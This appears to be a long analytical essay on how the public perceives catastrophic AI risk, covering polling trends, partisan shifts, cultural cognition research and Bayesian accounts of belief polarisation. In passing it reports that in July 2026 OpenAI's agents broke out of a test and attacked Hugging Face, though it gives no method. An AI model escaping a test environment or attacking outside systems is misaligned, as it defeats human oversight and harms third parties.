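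Some critics of extinction warnings fear that the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, the headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

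The two worries don't seem to compete when people can express both, but they do when a campaign has to choose one message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The aim was to find what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Participants answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Extinction came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

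This method measures only relative appeal. Even if all 18 messages were highly persuasive, one theme would still rank last. Each theme had only three messages, so a single unpopular one about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Participants signed no petitions, so the test can't show what they would have done. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they haven't experienced. Any of these could explain the result, but the experiment didn't test them.

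The researchers work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they have a stake in finding messages that work. They also say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so this result is slightly awkward for them. The result fits their earlier survey, in which about 10,000 people in five countries placed the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment on a list of problems.

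British polling shows that people can become more likely to name AI as a threat to human survival without becoming more likely to expect extinction. YouGov asked Britons which things were most likely to threaten human survival and let them name more than one. The share naming AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% about fifteen months later, after ChatGPT was released and AI researchers and company leaders publicly warned of extinction. Nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%. Over the last year of that period, the share of Britons expecting an extinction event in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%.

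A question that doesn't make people choose gives a very different impression. In another poll, YouGov found 75% of Britons at least somewhat concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Concern depends on both how likely people think something is and how bad it would be, so someone who gives extinction a 1% chance could sensibly say she is very concerned.

### Public concern before July 2026

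The longest regular series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question can show whether people have become more negative about AI in general, but not whether they think catastrophe is more likely. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives these results.

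| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change in public concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience. Overall concern has barely changed since then, though AI has become far more capable. Over the same period, Democrats have become more concerned and Republicans less.

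YouGov has repeatedly asked people in the United States how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and in November 43% were. The figure had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reports that it then rose during 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that by September 2026, concern was well above its 2023 level among liberals but about the same as in 2023 among conservatives.

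The fall to 36% is hard to explain as a response to evidence about AI. Systems improved quickly in those twenty months, and few researchers would say that this progress made extinction less likely. A better explanation is that people were paying less attention to the risk. The news was full of warnings about AI in the spring of 2023, and concern may have faded with the coverage. People might also have grown used to chatbots that hadn't harmed them, though the absence of harm from those chatbots is weak evidence about later systems.

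Concern about AI's other effects was already rising before the summer of 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose faster, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

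In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. In September, a researcher publicly left Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The polls provide little direct evidence that these events affected public opinion, though it would be surprising if none of them did.

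Pew Research Center's 2026 report *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* can't show whether the attack changed opinion, because its interviews took place on 22–28 June, two weeks before the attack. A later poll can show a change only if an earlier one asked the same question, and few of the published polls have an earlier match. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That figure is high, but a single poll can't show whether concern rose.

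Quinnipiac did repeat a more general question, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In September, the figures were 53% and 34%. The table lists this question with others that pollsters repeated in 2026.

| Poll and answer | Earlier figure | Later figure | Position relative to the July attack |
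|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | Both before |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: fewer jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Both before |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | Both before |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | One on each side |

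The two large rises came before the attack, and answers to the one question asked both before and after it hardly changed. This doesn't prove that the attack had no effect on beliefs about catastrophe, because someone could become more worried about extinction and still find AI useful for writing emails. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% of Americans said that AI is bad for society, but only 49% said that it is bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

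Reuters and Ipsos also repeated a question about AI's effect on society. The share of Americans who think the effect is negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* calls this the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. Both polls came after the attack, so the comparison is more relevant to the effect of the September warnings. The later poll had 1,277 respondents, and a three-point difference between samples of about that size could easily be chance.

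Polls with direct questions about human survival gave very different figures within a few weeks, mainly because the questions differed. In a mid-September Politico poll, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% of many jobs being lost.

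These polls worded their questions differently, so the gap between 73% and 33% a few weeks later doesn't show that fear of extinction collapsed. Roser also goes a little too far when he takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, because the words "concerned" and "could potentially" make the statement easy to accept. The October figure is probably a better guide to how many people see extinction as a serious prospect, though respondents had to decide for themselves what counts as a high risk.

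Another October poll, by the Associated Press and NORC, found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and about eight in ten want the government to make human control of AI a high priority. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a truck driver who brings up the film *Terminator* and says his main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks, but neither remark depends on anything that happened in July or later.

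YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September after a week of warnings, reports that worry was growing in Britain too. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost a quarter of Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Such answers are weak evidence about causes, because a person who had tired of chatbots anyway might accept the reason the pollster offered. Records of how often the same people used AI before and after the warnings would be more convincing.

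### What a panel study would add

A poll taken after an event also reflects whatever else happened around the same time. Between March and October 2026, Americans heard about the attack, but also about data centres, job losses and an election campaign in which AI was an issue. Even a clear rise in concern would therefore have several possible causes.

Ordinary polls also record only the net change. In the main round of the AI Impacts experiment, 35% of participants changed their answers, but the average moved by about one point because the rises and falls nearly cancelled out. Polling two separate samples, one before the argument and one after, would have shown almost no change. News of the attack could similarly have alarmed some people and reassured others, who saw that investigators had worked out what happened.

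A panel study would show whose beliefs had changed by asking the same people before and after an event. Roser notes that Pew drew its 2021 and 2026 samples from the same standing panel, so researchers may be able to link some members' answers, but only on the question about daily life. To study the effect of the attack on Hugging Face, researchers would need the same people's answers about catastrophic risk from June and August 2026, and would also have to ask them in August whether they had heard of the attack.

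Suppose that concern rose from 50% to 58% among people who had heard of the attack and from 48% to 53% among those who hadn't. The second group's five-point rise can't come directly from news of the attack, so the attack would account for at most about three of the first group's eight points. Even this assumes that concern would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. People who follow technology news may have been growing more worried anyway because of other things they had read.

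Random assignment would remove that problem. Researchers could describe a real but little-known incident to a randomly chosen half of a panel, then ask everyone for a probability of catastrophe a day later and again after some weeks. The other half should read a text about AI of similar length, because answers shifted even after people read an irrelevant argument about music.

Even if we knew that people had changed their estimates, we could not tell whether they had changed them by a reasonable amount without knowing what they had expected. A panel could check this by asking members in advance how much an event would change their estimates, as the 2023 collaboration did with its cruxes. If someone says in June that such an attack would raise her estimate from 5% to 10%, but still says 5% in August after hearing that one has happened, she should be able to point to something else that lowered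 her estimate.

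## How far do cultural values and politics shape beliefs about AI risk?

People who hear the same news about AI often come away with different worries. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that because a society faces more dangers than its members can worry about at once, people select the ones that help them defend their way of life. For example, someone who dislikes large corporations has a reason to fear pollution, because he can blame them for it, while someone who values free markets has a reason to think the same pollution harmless.

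Cultural theory sorts ways of life by two features. "Grid" is how strictly rules and ranks limit what a person may do, and "group" is how much of a person's life takes place within a close community. Each can be high or low, which gives four types.

| Way of life | Rules and ranks (grid) | Ties to a community (group) | Dangers that members tend to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Strong | Strong | Crime, disorder and disrespect for authority |
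| Egalitarian | Weak | Strong | Pollution, and technologies that concentrate power |
| Individualist | Weak | Weak | Regulation and anything else that obstructs markets |
| Fatalist | Strong | Weak | No consistent set, since worrying seems pointless |

The theory doesn't make a clear prediction about AI catastrophe. An egalitarian might fear that a few companies will control the technology, and an individualist might fear that governments will use the danger as an excuse to control the companies. But a permanent loss of human control would end every way of life in the table. Under the theory, people therefore have more reason to disagree about who is to blame and what to do than about whether extinction is possible.

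Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale University, and his colleagues developed a version of cultural theory that they could test with surveys, and called it cultural cognition. Their worldview scales place each person between hierarchy and equality, and between individualism and community. Agreeing that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights moves a person towards hierarchy, and agreeing that the government interferes too much in everyday life moves them towards individualism. The scales have no real place for fatalists, the people with little power and few allies whom the older theory puts in the corner that combines hierarchy and individualism. On Kahan's scales, a person in that corner is typically a conservative who supports business.

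Kahan proposed several ways in which values could affect beliefs about risk. People may use motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether they like its conclusion. They may also trust speakers who seem to share their values, remember examples that suit their group, or feel uneasy about a technology because they dislike the people who promote it. Kahan points out that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends if it differs from theirs.

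The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had instead started by asking why some hazards frighten almost everyone. In their psychometric studies, people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how many people they could kill at once. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, summarised most of the ratings. Dread is high for hazards that people can't control, didn't choose and expect to be deadly. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood by science. In one study, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths more closely, while the other groups gave more weight to the chance of a disaster.

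An AI catastrophe would rate very high on dread and unfamiliarity, so Slovic's account predicts worry in every political group, while Kahan's predicts a gap between groups. Both could be right, with dread raising everyone's concern and values raising some people's more than others'. Slovic and Kahan worked together on one of the best-known experiments on cultural cognition.

### Who counts as an expert, and what balanced information does

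In 2011, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published an experiment on how people decide who is an expert. They asked 1,500 American adults to imagine a friend who was making up his mind about climate change, the underground disposal of nuclear waste, or laws that let people carry hidden handguns. The friend was thinking of reading a scientist's book, and participants had to say whether the scientist was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. On each topic, everyone saw the same photograph and credentials, including a doctorate from one leading university and a professorship at another. The only difference was the excerpt they read from the book, which was randomly chosen to say either that the risk was high or that it was low.

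When the climate scientist described global warming as a real danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians, who favour equality and community, accepted him as an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When he called the evidence unsettled, hierarchical individualists were more likely than the other group to accept him. Participants judged the scientists on nuclear waste and handguns in the same way.

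This could explain why two groups disagree about what most experts think. If people stop counting a scientist as an expert when he disagrees with them, each group can sincerely believe that the experts are on its side. Majorities were one of the strongest cues in Johnson's experiments on disputing scientists, but in ordinary life people have to decide for themselves which scientists to count. Participants in those experiments also made little use of information about the scientists' values. People may learn more about whose side a scientist is on from his conclusion than from a sentence about his values.

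Kahan, Slovic and others published their other experiment in 2009, on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. It may be a closer parallel to AI catastrophe, because most of the roughly 1,850 American participants had heard little or nothing about the subject. One group read only a brief description of nanotechnology. The other also read two paragraphs of equal length, one about its possible benefits and one about its possible risks.

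Among people who saw only the description, about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians expected the benefits of nanotechnology to outweigh the risks. Among those who read the balanced paragraphs, about 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians did. Each group seems to have taken from the text what suited its values. Earlier polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, and some researchers had concluded that the public would come to like it as it learned more. Kahan and his colleagues found instead that people with pro-business values were more likely both to know about nanotechnology and to like it.

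If AI risk worked the same way, a fair summary of the arguments could divide the public further. Yet nanotechnology never became a major partisan issue in the United States, although many people have learned about it since 2009. A division that appears in a survey experiment may not appear in politics, because there it also needs politicians and journalists to sustain it.

### How much do values explain?

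In a review published in 2000, the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory had never explained more than 5–10% of the variation in how people perceive risks, while the psychometric approach explained about 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the gap of 65 percentage points over a climate scientist, because the experiments compared people with opposite values, and many people hold values somewhere in between. Kahan and his colleagues also chose climate change, nuclear waste and guns because Americans were already divided over them. Values may matter a great deal in a few such disputes and hardly at all for most hazards.

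Another objection is that the worldview scales come close to measuring politics. If someone says that the government interferes too much and also rejects warnings that would lead to more regulation, the two answers may express a single political opinion. This makes the correlations in ordinary surveys less informative, though it doesn't undermine the random assignment in the experiments. The scales also reflect political debates in the United States, where hostility to government and support for traditional social hierarchies often go together. They may not elsewhere.

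One prominent finding has also failed to replicate. In an experiment on gun control, Kahan and his colleagues reported that people who were good with numbers misread data in their own side's favour more than others did. In 2021, Emil Persson and his colleagues repeated the test with an analysis plan fixed in advance and didn't find that numerical skill made people more biased. The experiments on experts and nanotechnology didn't depend on numerical skill, so this result doesn't undermine them, but it is a reason to repeat them independently.

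### Values and attitudes to AI

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues applied Kahan's two scales to AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just finished a course on AI. Most of the students had worked in technology or science. The survey also measured general aversion to risk and "techno-skepticism", which covers discomfort with new technology and cynicism about its developers. Participants gave their views on AI in general and on six uses, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and weapons.

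Individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and techno-skepticism were all important predictors of people's attitudes. People who expected AI to benefit them or society were more willing to see it used, but this expectation did not similarly influence their views on governing it. The technically trained students supported using AI more than the public did, but they were no more supportive of regulating it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that, in earlier research on other technologies, people with technical experience often saw less risk, especially in their own field.

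Techno-skepticism is a weaker explanation than it looks, because cynicism about the developers of new technology already includes much of what a survey on AI would measure. Individualism and egalitarianism are further removed from AI, so their influence is more interesting. But the researchers assumed in their statistical model that values influence attitudes to AI and never the reverse. They argued that AI was too small a part of public debate to change anyone's basic values. That was reasonable in 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, but it would be harder to defend during an election campaign in which AI is an issue.

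Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, studied a trait of national cultures called uncertainty avoidance, which is how threatened a culture's members feel by unknown or ambiguous situations. It resembles ambiguity aversion, but it is scored for a whole country, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ten European countries in the study ranged from 23 for Denmark to 93 for Poland.

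The study used 7,855 people's answers to a European Union survey from November 2019. Half worried that it could be unclear who was responsible when AI went wrong, for instance after a crash involving a self-driving car, and 39% worried that there would be nobody to complain to. Both worries were more common in countries that scored high on uncertainty avoidance.

With only ten countries, it is hard to separate the effect of uncertainty avoidance from other differences between countries such as Poland and Denmark. Wilczek and colleagues tried to allow for differences in national media by grouping the countries into five pairs, such as Denmark with Sweden and Italy with France. Once a model allows for these groups, most of the remaining variation in uncertainty avoidance is within pairs, where the differences are small. Ireland and the United Kingdom have the same score, and Germany and Austria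 are five points apart. The result therefore depends heavily on a few pairs of neighbours.

Newer data also fit poorly with the idea that uncertainty avoidance drives caution about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The preference for safety over innovation was among the strongest in both the United Kingdom and Germany, which score 35 and 65 on uncertainty avoidance. It was weakest in China and India, and in China it could have been due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in those two countries care more about the economic growth AI might bring.

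Researchers showed people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose between them. The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. Left–right ideology made no detectable difference to their choices, but people who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, favoured safety more strongly.

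Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people's preferences depend mainly on how they perceive AI, not on ideology. This is close to Slovic's account, and they compare AI with nuclear energy. But the result doesn't show where those perceptions come from. If ideology made people see AI as dangerous, and this made them want regulation, comparing only people with the same perception of risk would hide ideology's influence. Their estimate of general support for regulation has this weakness because it includes both perceived risk and ideology. People's choices between proposals are better evidence, because there Lundgren and Tallberg compared people on the left and right directly and still found no difference.

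Pooling seven countries could hide differences between them, though. "Left" and "right" don't mean the same in China as in Brazil, and an effect in one country could cancel out an opposite effect in another. Ideology is also only one kind of value. People who favoured international cooperation, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty, preferred international rules for AI, so values did matter when the question was directly about them. The study covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and none of the proposals mentioned human extinction.

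### The parties change places

If lasting values determined Americans' attitudes to AI, the party whose supporters worried more in one year should usually have the more worried supporters a few years later. This can be tested with Pew Research Center data, which breaks down answers to a question about AI in daily life by party and counts independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited | Republicans minus Democrats (percentage points) |
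|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | +14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | +14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | +13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | +9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | −1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | −7 |

Republicans were clearly more worried about AI than Democrats until 2024, but Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows that the parties were equally worried by June 2025, though they differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI. Democrats have also become more likely than Republicans to expect job losses. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over twenty years, and in 2026 the figures were 68% and 75%.

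Attitudes to AI changed most among people with the strongest political views. Between 2023 and 2026, the share more concerned than excited rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. Millions of Americans can't have changed their basic values in three years, so the simple theory that hierarchy and individualism make people relaxed about technology can't explain the reversal.

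People may instead have learned which side their party was on. The Republican president, Donald Trump, promotes AI and has called warnings about it a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH reports, while the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Cultural cognition can accommodate this, because it holds that people fit their beliefs to their group's, and a group can change its position. But the theory would fit whichever party was more worried, so it is little help in predicting views about AI. It would need to explain which position each group will take before the group's leaders have spoken.

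The party in power could also affect the answers more directly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports a survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026. Asked how AI would affect the effectiveness of government over the next ten years, 32% of Republicans expected a positive impact and 22% a negative one, while 17% of Democrats expected a positive impact and 37% a negative one. Some respondents were probably thinking more about who would be using AI than about AI itself.

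Surveys of local US politicians suggest that party matters more for their views on AI policy than for their predictions about AI. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans mostly had similar expectations of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of a wide range of regulations. Between the two surveys, support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16.

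Those surveys came before the parties changed places on Pew's question. Hatz and colleagues cite research showing that once an issue has become polarised, voters tend to follow their own party's leaders and rely less on substantive arguments. If so, national leaders could divide voters on AI even where local officials had begun to agree.

### Party and catastrophe

Most of these studies concern attitudes to AI in general, not to catastrophe. Several polls from September and October 2026 covered broader dangers or the end of humanity and reported answers by party. The Politico rows below compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Trump.

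| Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| The risk that it will is at least moderate (Politico) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC News and The Washington Post) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
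| The risks of AI are very serious (Economist and YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality (ABC News and The Washington Post) | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The Politico figures come from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The 72% and 61% are each the sum of the three highest answers. The Blaze is a conservative outlet, but the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reports nearly the same totals, 70% and 60%, in *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, though it mistakenly presents them as the shares who called the risk moderate. The AP-NORC row is from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and the row on serious risks is from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*.

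Democrats and Harris voters gave the more worried answer in every row except the first. The gaps on extinction are smaller than the gap on inequality, which the parties argued about long before AI. This fits the idea that politics influences answers most readily when a question resembles an existing political dispute. The environment is another example. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about two thirds of Democrats (up from about half in 2025) and about four in ten Republicans are highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

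However, because these polls worded their questions differently, comparing them can't show precisely how the party gap depends on the subject. None of them asked for a numerical probability either, so a gap could appear without any disagreement about the probability if Democrats are more inclined to describe any given probability as high.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* seems to contradict the table. It describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September and concludes that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". People who expected AI to take jobs also tended to be more pessimistic about it in other ways. But a week later, AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between the parties.

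Both descriptions can be accurate, because a clear gap between two averages can leave most of the differences between individuals unexplained. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and nobody else. With 76% of one party and 54% of the other saying that AI is developing too fast, the share of all the variation in answers that party accounts for is:

((76% − 54%) ÷ 2)² ÷ (65% × 35%) ≈ 5%

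Here 65% is the average of the two parties and 35% is the remainder. By the same calculation, party explains about 3% of the variation in whether people see a high risk of extinction (40% in one party against 24% in the other), so it is a rather weak predictor of who fears extinction from AI. For the two groups who had read about nanotechnology, the figure is about 40%, though those groups were chosen for their opposite values.

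Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans think keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. They differ more over environmental harm, and the Los Angeles Times adds that the economy and competition with China matter more to Republicans. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* describes a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten voters, including majorities across the groups compared, preferred careful development to a rapid advance that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China.

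Americans are becoming more polarised about AI in general. The parties have been moving apart since 2025, and the most committed people in each have moved furthest. Opinion about catastrophic AI risk isn't polarised yet. Majorities on both sides see at least a moderate chance that AI will destroy humanity, and the same share on each side thinks it almost certain. That could change, because on YouGov's question about AI ending the human race, concern has risen among liberals since 2023 but not among conservatives. Some of the gap may not be specific to AI, since 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned when YouGov asked about any technology causing the end of the human race.

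Catastrophic AI risk may have escaped stronger polarisation partly because so few people vote on it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Nobody loses friends over a belief that rarely comes up among them, so under Kahan's explanation people have little reason to adjust it to fit their group. AI has since become more prominent in the midterm campaign, which may make disagreeing with one's group more socially risky.

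Party leaders have also sent mixed signals. In September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a far-right former adviser to Trump, headlined the same Washington event calling for stronger controls on AI. Republican voters are divided as well. In the ABC News and Washington Post poll, 80% of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he is handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

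An experiment modelled on Kahan's could show how far AI risk has become a political division. Researchers would show people an AI scientist with strong credentials, vary at random whether he puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 20%, and ask whether he is an expert. If liberals accepted him mainly at 20% and conservatives mainly at 1%, AI risk would have started to divide people as climate change does. The researchers should also tell some participants that Trump or Sanders agrees with the scientist. If answers split by party only when a politician is named, party loyalty would explain the split better than a deeper conflict over cultural values.

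## Can a belief shaped by culture be told from one shaped by evidence?

Suppose liberals accepted an AI scientist as an expert mainly when he put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and conservatives mainly when he put it at 1%. This split would be consistent with cultural cognition, but people who cared only about the truth could divide the same way if they started with different beliefs about AI or about the scientists who warn of it.

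### One warning, three conclusions

In Bayesian terms, a message is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the source would be more likely to send it if the claim were true than if it were false. Three hypothetical readers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then hear a scientist at an AI company warn that a catastrophe is coming.

One reader trusts the man giving the warning. She thinks there is an 80% chance he would give it if a catastrophe were coming and a 20% chance if it weren't, so her likelihood ratio is 4. Another reader thinks he wants attention and puts the chance of a warning at 90% in either case, a ratio of 1. A third thinks companies boast that harmless products are dangerously powerful but keep quiet about real dangers for fear of regulation. He puts the chance of a warning at 30% if a catastrophe is coming and 60% if it isn't, a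 ratio of one half.

| View of the warning | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 4 | 1/19 × 4 = 4/19 | 4 ÷ (4 + 19) ≈ 17% |
| Uninformative | 1 | 1/19 × 1 = 1/19 | 1 ÷ (1 + 19) = 5% |
| A sign of the opposite | 1/2 | 1/19 × 1/2 = 1/38 | 1 ÷ (1 + 38) ≈ 2.6% |

The readers agreed before the warning, and now the highest estimate is almost seven times the lowest, even though none of them made an error in updating. So when two groups move apart after the same news, that alone doesn't prove motivated reasoning.

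A message also gives people evidence about its source. Suppose two other readers think a scientist is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable one would give a warning 90% of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 10% of the time if it weren't, while an unreliable one would give it half the time regardless. For a reader who starts at 5%, the chance that a reliable scientist would give the warning is:

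0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

An unreliable scientist has a 50% chance of giving the warning, so after hearing it she should think him only 14 ÷ (14 + 50), or about 22%, likely to be reliable. A reader who starts at 60% should think him about 54% likely to be reliable. The scientist's conclusion alone has made one reader distrust him and the other trust him slightly more. Participants in Kahan's expert-recognition experiment may have done something similar. Yet both readers should raise their estimates of the risk, from 5% to about 11% and from 60% to about 78%, because each still thinks the scientist might be reliable.

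### When reasonable people move apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when the same evidence can move people's beliefs in opposite directions even though they update correctly. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

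If Alice and Bob agreed about how the position on the board depended on who was stronger, seeing it would have to shift their beliefs in the same direction, however far apart they started. Their beliefs can shift in opposite directions only because they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. For a warning about AI, that could be the company's honesty.

Jern and colleagues used this idea to reinterpret a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't, and both groups became more confident in their original view. Suppose studies usually support the experts when the experts are right, but give mixed results when the experts are wrong. Two conflicting studies are then evidence that the experts are wrong. If supporters and opponents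 each believe most experts disagree with them, both should become more confident. With the probabilities in the paper's example, a supporter goes from 80% to about 88% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and an opponent from 20% to about 12%.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 data can't rule out that the participants reasoned this way. They also ran simulations with randomly chosen beliefs, in which people moved apart in about 5% to 12% of trials. Rational polarisation is therefore more than a freak case, though simulations with random beliefs can't show how often it happens in politics.

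A 1991 study of nuclear power by Scott Plous is closer to the AI dispute. Supporters and opponents read the same account of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and each side became more certain of its view. Supporters may have expected breakdowns and cared whether safety systems worked, while opponents may have thought a safe plant wouldn't break down. The attack on Hugging Face could divide optimists and pessimists about AI in the same way.

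Jern and colleagues tested their account on 417 people and found mixed support. Participants diagnosed an imaginary patient from a chart of past cases, then saw two contradictory test results. All groups saw the same pattern of past cases but different test results. In one group, the tests pointed to a common disease and a rare one, which made it reasonable to dismiss the second result and become more certain of the original diagnosis. Among those who also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of this group became more certain, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests named only broad classes of disease. Without that prompt, people whose tests pointed to a common and a rare disease most often became less certain. Participants' existing knowledge affected their responses, but many didn't update as the theory recommends.

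Cook and Lewandowsky's *Rational Irrationality* (2016) applies the same kind of model to climate change. Like the hypothetical reader who took the warning as a sign of the opposite, a small group of American conservatives in the study distrusted climate scientists so strongly that hearing about the scientific consensus made them less convinced of human-caused warming.

Calling such people rational only means that they apply Bayes's rule correctly to their own assumptions. This can be a weak standard, as a simulation in *Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) shows. The simulated scientists and contrarians all start with a 1% belief in human-caused climate change and update by Bayes's rule. But the scientists usually look at 15 or 30 years of temperatures, while the contrarians usually look at three and also skew the trend they see. The contrarians can go on resisting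 the evidence while applying the rule correctly.

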